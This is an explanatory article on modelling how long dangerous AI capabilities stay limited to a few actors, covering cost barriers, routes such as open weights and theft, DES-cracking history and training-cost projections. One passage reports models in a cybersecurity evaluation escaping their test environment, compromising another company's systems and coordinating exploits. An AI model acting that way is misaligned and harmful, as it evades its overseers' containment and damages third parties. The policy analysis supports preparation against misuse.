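# Timeline models of how dangerous AI capabilities spread

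## The barriers, the actors and the dates to be estimated

A timeline model of AI proliferation estimates how long a dangerous capability stays limited to a few actors. Proliferation means the spread of the capability, as in nuclear arms control. The model starts from the date an AI system first shows the capability, for example finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. It then estimates when each kind of actor might obtain it, such as a rival company, a government, a criminal group or a single person. These estimates matter to governments, AI developers and people who defend computer networks or public health, because the delay gives them time to prepare.

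*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm.

A timeline model tracks a fixed capability as the technology improves. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Helen Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best systems of the day, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. The best system costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching an earlier level drops quickly. By contrast, the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb has not kept shrinking. Toner writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

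No single date marks when everyone will have a dangerous AI capability, because the date depends on who wants it, how they plan to get it and which barriers remain on that route. For example, a criminal group that can download a trained model does not have to wait for training to become cheap, but it may have to wait for something else, such as machines large enough to run the model.

### Making a system and running it

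During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, using very large amounts of data. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy the model and run it. Running a trained model is called inference. Developers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model whose training run passed 10^25 FLOP.

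The *development barrier* is the money, computing power and skill needed to produce a system with the capability. It is usually, but not always, the highest of the three barriers. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous biological capabilities could also come from small specialised models. A timeline based on a giant training run would miss such capabilities.

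The *operating barrier* is the cost of running an existing system for long enough to complete one harmful task or campaign. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. Because attempts can fail, the barrier also depends on the success rate. If one $85 attempt in twenty succeeds, the expected cost of a success is $1,700. A weak model with a low price per attempt can therefore cost more per success than a stronger model with a higher price.

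The *chip requirement* is the number and kind of processors needed to run the system at all. Memory matters most, because the processors have to hold the weights while they work. A trillion weights at one byte each fill 1,000 gigabytes. An actor who can rent processors by the hour can meet much of this requirement as an operating cost. An actor who cannot rent, because of export controls or fear of leaving records, has to own the hardware, and money alone may not be enough to get it.

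### Four routes to the same capability

A route is a way of getting the capability, and each route leaves different barriers standing.

| Route | Barriers that remain | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Train a system | Development, operating, chips | Nothing further |
| Download released weights | Operating, chips | A developer publishes a model with the capability |
| Steal weights | Operating, chips | A theft succeeds |
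| Use someone else's service | Operating, as a fee | The provider lets the user in and its safeguards fail |

Several shortcuts, including distillation and stolen know-how, lower the development barrier without removing it. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says DeepSeek caught up quickly with OpenAI this way. On stolen know-how, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that a thief who takes a weight file has a working capability immediately, but one who takes a training technique still needs computing power, data and engineers to use it.

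Downloading became a serious route when large developers began to publish model weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. Models released this way are called open-weight models. AISI notes that their developers can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards. However, the US telecommunications agency NTIA points out that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal requests to take them down are more effective.

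Someone who steals a model also avoids the cost of training it. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights warned that an attacker who obtained them could abuse the model almost without restraint. A leak can also let everyone else download the model. In 2023 Meta meant to license its first LLaMA model only to verified researchers, but *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* recounts that within a week someone had posted it on the message board 4chan.

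A person who uses a model through the developer's website or programming interface needs neither the weights nor the chips. The developer runs the model on its own machines, so it can refuse harmful requests, but it does not always do so. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using mostly closed AI systems to plan attacks.

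The routes affect one another. As training gets cheaper, more organisations hold weights of a given quality, and each of them could publish the weights or have them stolen.

### Budgets and dates

An actor class is a group with similar budgets, skills and access to chips. Leading laboratories, states, other companies, criminal groups and individuals make a workable set. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a five-step scale of attackers on AI companies, from an amateur with $1,000 to a top-priority state operation with $1 billion. These are budgets for a break-in, so they are only a proxy for what the same attackers might spend on training or running a model.

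The formula below and the rule for combining barriers are this reference's own formalisation, not a standard result. Suppose a barrier costs C₀ at first appearance and falls by a factor g every year. After t years it costs C₀/gᵗ. An actor with budget B can pay once that figure has come down to B, which happens after

t = ln(C₀/B) / ln(g) years.

If B already covers C₀, the wait is zero. A cost of $100 million that falls 3-fold a year reaches $1 million after ln(100)/ln(3), or 4.2 years, and one that falls 10-fold a year reaches it after 2 years. The table shows the waits for the five budgets, calculated the same way.

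| Budget | Attacker on the RAND scale | Wait at 3-fold a year | Wait at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Top-priority state operation | None | None |
| $10 million | Standard operation by a leading state-backed group | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $1 million | Crime syndicate | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $10,000 | Lone professional hacker | 8.4 years | 4 years |
| $1,000 | Amateur | 10.5 years | 5 years |

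Threefold is close to the historical gain from better training methods alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Tenfold is a fast case for comparison.

Because the formula uses a logarithm, the estimated waits are less sensitive to errors in the starting cost than to errors in g. If the starting cost is wrong by a factor of three, every non-zero wait in the 3-fold column changes by just one year. An error in g lengthens or shortens all of them proportionally, here by a factor of about two. The value of g can also change, since it depends on researchers publishing their methods and manufacturers selling better chips. *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* observes that leading laboratories now publish very little, so costs may fall more slowly for outsiders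 than for the laboratories themselves. Growing budgets shorten the waits. If B rises by a factor of h each year, gh replaces g in the formula.

### Combining the barriers

An actor must clear every barrier on a route to gain the capability that way, so the route's date is the date when the last barrier is cleared. One route is enough, so the overall date is that of the earliest route. The calculation uses the date of a publication or theft in the same way as the date when a cost comes within budget.

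Suppose a criminal group has $1 million (all figures here are invented). Training the system costs $100 million, falling 3-fold a year, so the group could afford it after 4.2 years. A developer publishes an equivalent model after nine months. Running it on rented processors would cost a few thousand dollars, but the group does not dare to rent them. Buying the hardware to run it costs $3 million, falling 1.5-fold a year, so the group could afford that after 2.7 years. If nobody steals the weights and every service provider keeps the group out, it gets the capability after 2.7 years, regardless of the cost of training. That falls to nine months if the group finds a company that rents processors without asking questions.

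The calculation compares each barrier with the whole budget separately, so it overstates what an actor can afford when training and operation come out of the same budget. It also treats the dates of thefts and publications as known, although a forecaster can only give them probabilities. The earliest of several uncertain dates tends to fall sooner than the central estimate for any one of them, and leaving out a route can only make the forecast too late.

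### The preparation window and its starting date

The *preparation window* is the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and access to it by actors likely to do harm. Toner calls it an adaptation buffer, and *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* calls it a nonproliferation window. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a critical period before groups with fewer resources catch up. The window has much the same purpose in each case. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes the general argument that society should adapt to what AI systems can do as well as try to modify them. Toner's examples of adaptation include stockpiling protective equipment and helping critical infrastructure operators rework their cybersecurity.

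The window's opening date is less clear. A company's model can have a capability well before any announcement, and the public release may come months later or never. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, models in training were coordinating exploits weeks before that attack, so dating the window from OpenAI's disclosure would put its start too late.

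Pilz and colleagues caution that, without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after the model is widely available, including to malicious users. The window would then have closed before anyone knew it existed. Toner would start the window earlier, when the capability can be clearly forecast. Her example is an OpenAI safety document which stated that the company's models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

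First appearance here means the earliest date on which someone has shown that an AI system has the capability, whether or not outsiders could use that system. An internal test counts if reliable evidence of it emerges later. Often only release dates are public, and AISI measures from one release to another, which leaves out any time the first model spent inside the company. Defenders could not have used that time unless the developer told them about the capability, so the window measured from first appearance can be longer than the one they get.

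How much a three-month error matters depends on the route. It hardly changes a training estimate of 4.2 years, but it is half of a six-month window. In AISI's latest comparison, open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability.

### Access and harm

A developer's list of approved users can omit people who have access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a small group of companies that included Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported later that month that the company was looking into unauthorised access through an outside vendor. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Greek news site Liberal.gr, the unauthorised users had been running Mythos since the day it was announced, mainly to experiment. If that is right, they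 apparently did not intend to do damage.

Actors who intend damage need more than a model. CSIS describes a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are expertise, money, materials, equipment and access. AI can supply some of the missing rungs. A state laboratory may need only one or two, while a novice with the same model may still lack most of them.

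In biology, people who get expert advice from AI can still be far from a finished weapon, so the two need separate dates in a timeline model. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial in which 153 participants did the physical laboratory work found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed several stages of it. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

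In cyber attacks the two dates are closer together, because the whole operation happens on computers. They still differ, because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, which real targets often have. Because of this kind of gap, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) argue that preventing some misuse will require restricting the non-AI capabilities an attacker needs. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one such measure, and it can still work after the model has spread.

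## Breaking the DES cipher, 1977 to 2006

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 to protect unclassified computer data. Cryptographers knew from the start how to break it, but a machine fast enough to do so cost too much. That cost fell publicly over the next 29 years, so the history of DES is an unusually complete record of a dangerous capability spreading.

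DES scrambles data with a key, a string of 56 ones and zeros that the sender and receiver share. There are 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who has one piece of text in both its original and its encrypted form can encrypt the original under one key after another until the result matches. On average, the attacker finds the right key after trying half of them. Cryptographers call this exhaustive key search. It takes no insight into the cipher, and the keys are easy to divide among chips, so a thousand chips finish in a thousandth of the time one chip would need.

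### Four machines

The US government published the DES algorithm for comment in March 1975, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the US standards agency NIST. Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer at Stanford, thought its 56-bit key was too short. In *Foreword to Cracking DES* (1998), he recalls first guessing that a machine that could find a key in a week would cost $650 million. By the time he and Martin Hellman published their analysis in June 1977, the estimate was $20 million for a machine that could do it in a day.

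The standards agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards, had asked 20 outside experts the same question in August 1976. Its *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976) gives a similar price for a machine that could break DES in a day, several tens of millions of dollars, but says that nobody could have one running before 1990.

The next milestone was Wiener's (1993) *Efficient DES Key Search*, which gave a design for a machine, detailed down to the individual logic gates of its chips. Nobody built it. The machine would cost $1 million and find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Developing it would take three people ten months and cost another $500,000. Within weeks, Gilmore (1993) publicised the design on a mailing list in *Crack DES in 3.5 hours for only $1,500,000!*, and the price in the title matches the machine and development costs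 combined.

Five years later John Gilmore led a project to build such a machine at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group in San Francisco. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives a budget of $210,000, with $80,000 for design and testing and $130,000 for materials. The final cost was under $250,000. The core team had fewer than ten people, none of them full-time, and volunteers wrote the control software. The design called for an average of 4.5 days per key. In a public contest in July 1998 the machine took only 56 hours, because the key happened to be in the first quarter of the possibilities it searched.

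*Breaking Ciphers with COPACOBANA* (Kumar, Paar and colleagues, 2006) described a machine made of 120 reprogrammable chips that anyone could buy. The machine cost less than $10,000 and took 8.7 days on average to find a DES key.

| Year | Machine | Price | Time per key | Price scaled to one key a day | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman (estimate) | $20 million | About a day | $20 million | A state |
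| 1993 | Wiener (design) | $1 million, plus development | 3.5 hours | $146,000 | A large company |
| 1998 | EFF (built) | Under $250,000 | 4.5 days | $1.1 million | A small non-profit |
| 2006 | COPACOBANA (built) | Under $10,000 | 8.7 days | $87,000 | A lone professional |

### How fast the price fell

The price fell 2,000-fold, from $20 million to $10,000, which means it halved every 2.6 years. But the 2006 machine takes nearly nine times as long per key as the one Diffie and Hellman had in mind. EFF notes that twice the money buys roughly twice the speed, so multiplying each machine's price by the number of days it takes per key gives the price of a machine that finds one key a day. By that measure, the price fell 230-fold and halved every 3.7 years (or every 4.2 years if the day in the 1977 estimate was the time needed to try every key). The annual factor g is then only about 1.2, compared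 with almost 3 for AI training methods.

The scaled price rose between 1993 and 1998, mainly because the two figures measure different things. Wiener priced a large machine with 57,600 chips and excluded development costs. EFF's figure covers the whole project, for a machine with about 1,500 chips. Even on materials alone, EFF paid four times as much as Wiener's design implied for the same speed.

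Designs with the same budget are easier to compare. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists a 1984 design that would find a key in two weeks with $1 million of chips. Wiener estimated that a chip presented in 1992 would have cut that to eight days. His own 1993 design took 3.5 hours, and Kumar and colleagues cite an update in which he cut the time to 35 minutes. So the search time fell by less than half in eight years, then 55-fold in one year, then sixfold in about four.

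The 55-fold jump came mostly from a cheaper chip and from pipelining, which works like an assembly line. Each chip had 16 keys in progress at once and finished testing one every clock cycle. The jump did not depend on waiting for better chip technology, since Wiener deliberately used a mature manufacturing process. Better design played the same role in codebreaking that algorithmic efficiency plays in AI training, and the gain came in a single step that a smooth trend would have missed.

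Earlier predictions of the falling cost of breaking DES were less accurate than *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) suggested when it called them "dead-on". Diffie describes a 1981 forecast by Robert Jueneman that a $10 million machine would find a key every two seconds by 1995. Wiener's design would take 21 minutes at that price, about 600 times as long. Two other researchers underestimated progress. They expected a $1 million machine in 1995 to take nine days, about 60 times as long as the machine Wiener designed in 1993 for the same price.

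Diffie's revision from $650 million and a week to $20 million and a day is a 228-fold change, almost exactly as much as the scaled price fell over the following 29 years. An error of that size in the starting cost moves the forecast by about five years when a barrier falls threefold a year, but by nearly three decades at the rate seen for DES.

### Who could search, and who prepared

In 1977 only a state, or perhaps a very large company, would have spent $20 million on reading other people's messages. By 1993 the cost had fallen so much that, according to Diffie, Wiener remarked that one director at his company could have hidden it in a departmental budget. A crime syndicate with $1 million, the budget for such groups on the RAND scale of attackers, could have paid for the development and a half-size machine that took seven hours per key.

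EFF then made its design public. Anyone copying the machine could skip the $80,000 for design and testing but still had to pay $130,000 for materials. Kumar and colleagues considered EFF's approach impractical for smaller organisations, partly because it required access to a chip factory. Their own machine avoided this by using chips already on sale, and they concluded that "nearly everyone" could now attack older DES systems.

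Volunteers could also break DES almost for free by pooling their computers over the internet. One such network won the first contest to find a DES key in 1997, and Clayton records up to 14,000 machines taking part on a single day. Another needed 39 days to find a key in early 1998. But Diffie points out that such networks are useless to anyone who has to keep the work secret. A spy or a criminal still needed private hardware, at the prices in the table.

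The capability's first appearance is hard to date. The volunteers gave the first public demonstration in 1997, but Clayton notes that people expected major governments to have been running search machines for years. If the preparation window opens when a capability can be clearly forecast, as Toner proposes, it opened in 1977, and defenders had about two decades before a small private group built a search machine.

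DES users made poor use of the time they had to switch. Triple-DES, which runs the cipher three times with different keys, was a good remedy, and Wiener recommended it in 1993 as a fairly painless change. Yet EFF cites a December 1997 count that found DES in between a third and half of encryption products on the market. Owners had invested heavily in DES equipment, and officials gave them little reason to replace it. In June 1997 the director of the FBI and the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress that the government could not break such encryption by brute force. Early in 1998 a senior Justice Department official testified that breaking one message had taken 14,000 computers more than four months, and that the FBI had no such resources. That July, EFF's machine broke a DES message by brute force.

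Replacing DES could not protect messages that had already been recorded. An eavesdropper who had saved DES traffic in the 1980s could decrypt it in 1998, and Diffie warned that all such messages were now vulnerable. In 2006 Kumar and colleagues found DES still in use in older systems.

### Public encryption and export controls

While codebreaking got cheaper, strong encryption was reaching the public. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, a cipher with two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it, so two strangers can communicate securely without first sharing a secret. They published the method within a year. But RSA involves arithmetic on very large numbers, so using it, like cracking DES, required computing power as well as knowledge of the method. Felix Choussat writes in *How Powerful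 AIs Get Cheap* (2025) that ordinary consumers did not have enough computing power for RSA until the early 1990s. The delay nearly bankrupted the company set up to sell RSA.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that used RSA to protect email on personal computers. Copies soon spread abroad. US law restricted the export of strong encryption, and federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had violated that law before dropping the case in 1996.

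Export controls could not stop the spread of a method that people could print. EFF published the plans for its DES-cracking machine only in a printed book, because putting them on the internet might have been a crime. A research group in Belgium then began scanning the source code from the book, according to COSIC's *EFF DES Cracker Source Code*. Meanwhile, EFF was backing a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, a professor who wanted to publish encryption research online. O'Reilly, the book's publisher, reported in 1998 that the case was before a federal appeals court. In January 2000 the US government relaxed the rules to let companies export most retail encryption products after a single review.

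The controls did have an effect before then, but it did not help security. EFF, which was campaigning against them, complained that the government refused export licences for secure products unless they included a way for third parties to decrypt the messages. Companies selling worldwide therefore had a reason to keep using weak ciphers. The controls were meant to keep strong encryption from foreign adversaries, but they also helped keep DES in use while the cost of breaking it fell.

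### AI compared with cryptography and nuclear weapons

Choussat argues that AI resembles cryptography more than nuclear weapons. AI models and encryption programs are both expensive to design and almost free to copy, and they become accessible to more people as computing gets cheaper. Both have commercial value and committed advocates of open publication, and both spread across borders over the internet. Choussat argues that the US government lost control of encryption mainly because computing became cheap, and that it should expect the same with AI.

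This description of how capabilities spread fits the history fairly well. RSA took about 14 years to go from a published method to a popular free program, and the cost of a DES key search fell from a state's budget to a lone professional's in 29 years. Nuclear weapons are different because each one needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium, and enrichment has stayed costly enough for a handful of states to keep most of the control.

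PGP ran on a home computer, but the largest AI models need far more memory than a home computer has. In that respect a large model is closer to EFF's machine, whose plans anyone could copy but whose chips each new owner had to buy. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments have something physical to control. Choussat attributes much of China's difficulty in matching Western AI hardware to export controls since 2022, but expects the effect to be temporary. For a lasting solution, Choussat draws on the nuclear example and suggests that the United States and China might jointly keep the most powerful systems from everyone else.

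The comparison is weakest on what happens after the capability has spread. Choussat notes that encryption mostly protects people, and that the spread of cheap computing would have been a national security failure if it had favoured codebreakers instead. DES is the closest real example of that scenario. Breaking a cipher used around the world did become cheap, but the lasting damage was limited because defenders could switch to another cipher.

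The switch was possible because each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work but adds very little to the defender's. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which replaced DES in 2001, has keys of at least 128 bits, 72 more than DES. Even if the cost of searching halved every year and a half, as it did between Wiener's two designs, it would be more than a century before a 128-bit search cost as little as a DES search does now. This assumes that no human or AI finds an attack on the cipher that is faster than trying every key.

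Few dangerous AI capabilities can be countered as simply as DES-breaking was, with a longer key. If AI makes software flaws easy to find, it can also help developers fix them, but every organisation still has to install the fixes. Owners of DES equipment were slow to replace it even with 20 years' warning. Biology has no equivalent of a longer key, because a vaccine has to be developed for each new disease and then given to people one at a time.

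## A model of falling training costs

The cost of breaking DES fell because chips got cheaper and engineers found better ways to use them. The cost of training an AI system to a fixed level of performance falls for similar reasons. Pilz and colleagues' formal model of this decline explains why actors with less money reach a capability later, and why the richest developers can stay ahead even as others catch up with those developers' older systems, though it gives no dates.

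### From money to performance

An actor who wants to train a system spends i dollars on computing. The money buys b operations, and the number depends on hardware price performance, written f_h:

b = f_h(i)

The operations then produce a model with performance p. How much performance they produce depends on algorithmic efficiency, written f_a:

p = f_a(b)

Putting the two together gives performance as a function of money:

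p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so the same investment buys more performance each year, provided the actor has enough training data.

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the real world, such as solving a coding problem. Pilz and colleagues assume that a model gains an unspecified "Capability X" when its performance passes a certain level. Performance rises gradually with computing power, but a capability can appear suddenly, as three-digit addition did in language models. This makes it hard to predict what a system with a particular dangerous capability will cost to train.

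The equations contain no rates of improvement. The simplest way to add them is to suppose that each year better algorithms divide the number of operations needed by a, and a dollar buys h times as many operations. If a training run costs C₀ when it first appears, it costs C₀/(ah)ᵗ t years later, so the factor g in the earlier formula for waiting times equals a × h. Hernandez and Brown (2020) also observe that the two kinds of progress multiply, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*.

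### Access and performance effects

As efficiency rises over time, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls (the *access effect*), and the performance that a given investment buys rises (the *performance effect*). If efficiency improves fourfold, a system that used to cost $4 million now costs $1 million, so more actors can afford it. An actor who still spends $4 million gets a system that would previously have cost $16 million.

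Pilz and colleagues took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applies them to training data instead of computing power. There, f(d) is the performance of a system trained on an amount of data d. Better methods might have the same effect as adding a fixed amount of data, f(d + c), or as multiplying the data the actor already has, f(a × d). The multiple corresponds to the constant yearly rates used here.

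Deepfakes became more worrying when one system needed only 32 video frames of a person instead of thousands of hours of footage. But Tucker and colleagues did not conclude that wider access always means more harm, because defenders gain access too, and the net effect depends on whether they or attackers benefit more.

To show how a capability spreads, Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, spend significant sums but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors include individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. At the start, nobody can train a system with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investors can train one first, then the secondary actors, and finally the compute-limited actors.

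In Heim and Pilz's version of the model, the large investor already has a more dangerous Capability Y by the time a secondary actor reaches X. The leader might then use its stronger system for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers with weaker systems can exploit them. Defence may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one.

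### Yearly rates in two examples

One of Pilz and colleagues' two examples of falling costs is training a system to correctly classify 93% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. This cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year.

The other example is GPT-3, a language model that cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

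The ImageNet figure agrees well with separate measurements of its two causes. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a gain of 1.4-fold a year. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying these two gains gives about 3.6-fold a year. The GPT-3 figure is weaker evidence, since it covers only two years and depends on a company's claim about its own product.

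If training costs fall 3.8-fold a year, an actor with $1 million reaches each capability about three and a half years after a leader with $100 million. An actor with $10,000 needs another three and a half years. The gap is the same for every capability because it depends only on the ratio of the budgets and how fast costs fall.

Progress is less even than these averages. Pilz and colleagues note that image recognition improved through separate inventions, not through smooth halving every nine months. The cost of breaking DES also fell in jumps, so a yearly rate that is roughly right over a decade can be badly wrong for the next twelve months.

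### When the simple assumptions fail

In the basic model, budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and actors use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions and also consider what happens when performance stops improving.

Performance can reach a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters. There are also practical ceilings, as when a voice-controlled device needs to recognise only a few commands and gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, others catch up. The leaders can then lose their advantage in defence, though the date on which a small actor gets Capability X stays the same. The leaders could still run more copies of their models than a poorer attacker could.

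Leaders also increase their spending. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If training costs fall 3.8-fold a year, a leader that triples its budget reaches its next capability about ten months sooner, while an actor with a fixed budget still gets that capability on the same date. The preparation window is therefore longer because it starts earlier, but defenders' deadline doesn't change.

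Secrecy more directly affects when others catch up. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods still spread through leaks, employees who change jobs, and independent discovery. In the extreme case where outsiders get better chips but no better methods, their training costs would take more than 13 years to fall 100-fold, instead of three and a half. Some leading developers also design their own chips, which may give them cheaper computing than their competitors can buy.

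The equations also leave out the advantage of a skilled team. Pilz and colleagues caution that training on thousands of chips is a difficult engineering problem, so having the money does not guarantee a powerful model.

The model does not cover actors who get a system without training it themselves, though falling training costs still affect them. An individual who wants to download a system for free must wait until the cost of training it falls within the budget of some developer willing to publish it. That budget may be far larger than the individual's own.

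### Scharre's projections from 2024

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, projects this kind of decline in dollars and by date. It starts from an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's final training run in 2022, and assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months and chip price performance every 2.1 years. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training to a fixed standard by a factor of about 3.7 each year.

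| Leading model trained in | Cost at the time | Projected cost of matching it later |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50 million | $4 million in 2024, $250,000 in 2026 |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | $30 million in 2029, $2 million in 2031 |
| 2028 | About $10 billion | $160 million in 2031, $10 million in 2033 |

On these figures, training a frontier model becomes affordable only to very rich companies and states, while much smaller organisations can afford to match earlier frontier models. The prices cover only the final training run. Scharre estimated the full cost of the largest models of the time, including experiments and earlier runs, at around $100 million.

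The projections are sensitive to the assumed speed of algorithmic progress. Scharre cited a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months for the doubling time. Across that range, if the other assumptions stay the same, matching GPT-4 in 2026 could cost from about $25,000 to $1 million.

Scharre also considered an actor cut off from new chips by export controls. With better algorithms alone, that actor could match GPT-4 for $7 million in 2024, compared with $4 million for actors with new chips. Scharre projected that training a leading 2026 model on old chips would initially cost over $10 billion, falling to around $50 million by 2030. But the $50 million figure appears to include chip improvements that the actor would not have. At the stated rate for algorithms alone, the cost would fall from $10 billion to only about $190 million by 2030, and would take more than five years, not four, to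 reach $50 million. Export controls would still delay access to a fixed capability by only a few years, as Scharre concluded, but the delay would be longer than those figures suggest.

The same arithmetic creates a problem for rules based on the size of a training run. In October 2023 the Biden administration ordered developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Scharre estimated that such a run would cost $155 million in 2024 and still cost $30 million in 2029, so fairly few actors could afford one during the 2020s. But with better algorithms and cheaper chips, a developer could match the resulting model's performance for less than $1 million by 2028, using far fewer operations. If that level of performance turned out to be dangerous, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch new models that reached it.

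### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Scharre's figure for algorithmic progress, about 2.7-fold a year, now looks low for developers who are catching up. Researchers disagree widely about the true rate, partly because they measure different things.

The early estimates came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. That is 1.7-fold a year, well below the 2.5-fold later measured at 93% accuracy. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that the estimate depends on the performance target chosen. Older methods can reach an easy target with a little more computing power, so newer methods seem to add little. For a hard target, older methods might need an almost unlimited amount, which makes newer ones seem to account for nearly all the progress.

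For language models, the usual figure is threefold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho and colleagues. Their data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The figure therefore leaves out the large gains developers have since made in post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem.

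Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale. Its main estimate is that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about 6-fold a year, with a range of 1-fold to 50-fold. As a more direct check, the researchers looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computation. They found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but considered this method quite unreliable because they had so little data.

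In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, used a similar direct method and trusted it more. The researcher chose a series of scores on an index combining ten tests. For each score, the researcher found the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them, and drew a line through them over time. The median yearly reduction in computation across the scores was 16-fold, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold.

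These figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce a result that someone else has already achieved. Developers who are catching up know that the result is possible and can train on the stronger model's outputs. Catch-up is therefore the more relevant measure for proliferation, but it is a weaker guide to how quickly the leaders will advance.

The 60-fold figure is probably too high. The results in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* vary from twofold a year at one score to nearly 30,000-fold at another, and some cover only a few months. Developers may also have trained newer models specifically for the tests, or accidentally included test questions in the training data. A reader who raised these problems in the comments also argued that two unusually expensive models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the results. When the researcher repeated the analysis without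 them, the median was still 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The reader accepted this answer about the two models but still considered the method unreliable.

The researcher's own overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index. The researcher predicted that by September 29, 2026, someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The sceptical reader, who disagreed much more with the method than with this forecast, predicted about 3 × 10^23, or roughly a thirteenth.

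The MIRI analysis also provides a partial check on Scharre's projection. The computation needed to train a model at roughly GPT-4's level fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or about 150-fold in total. Scharre's assumption implies a fall of about 10-fold over the same period. Even if the tests considerably overstate the progress, Scharre's projection for matching GPT-4 was probably too slow.

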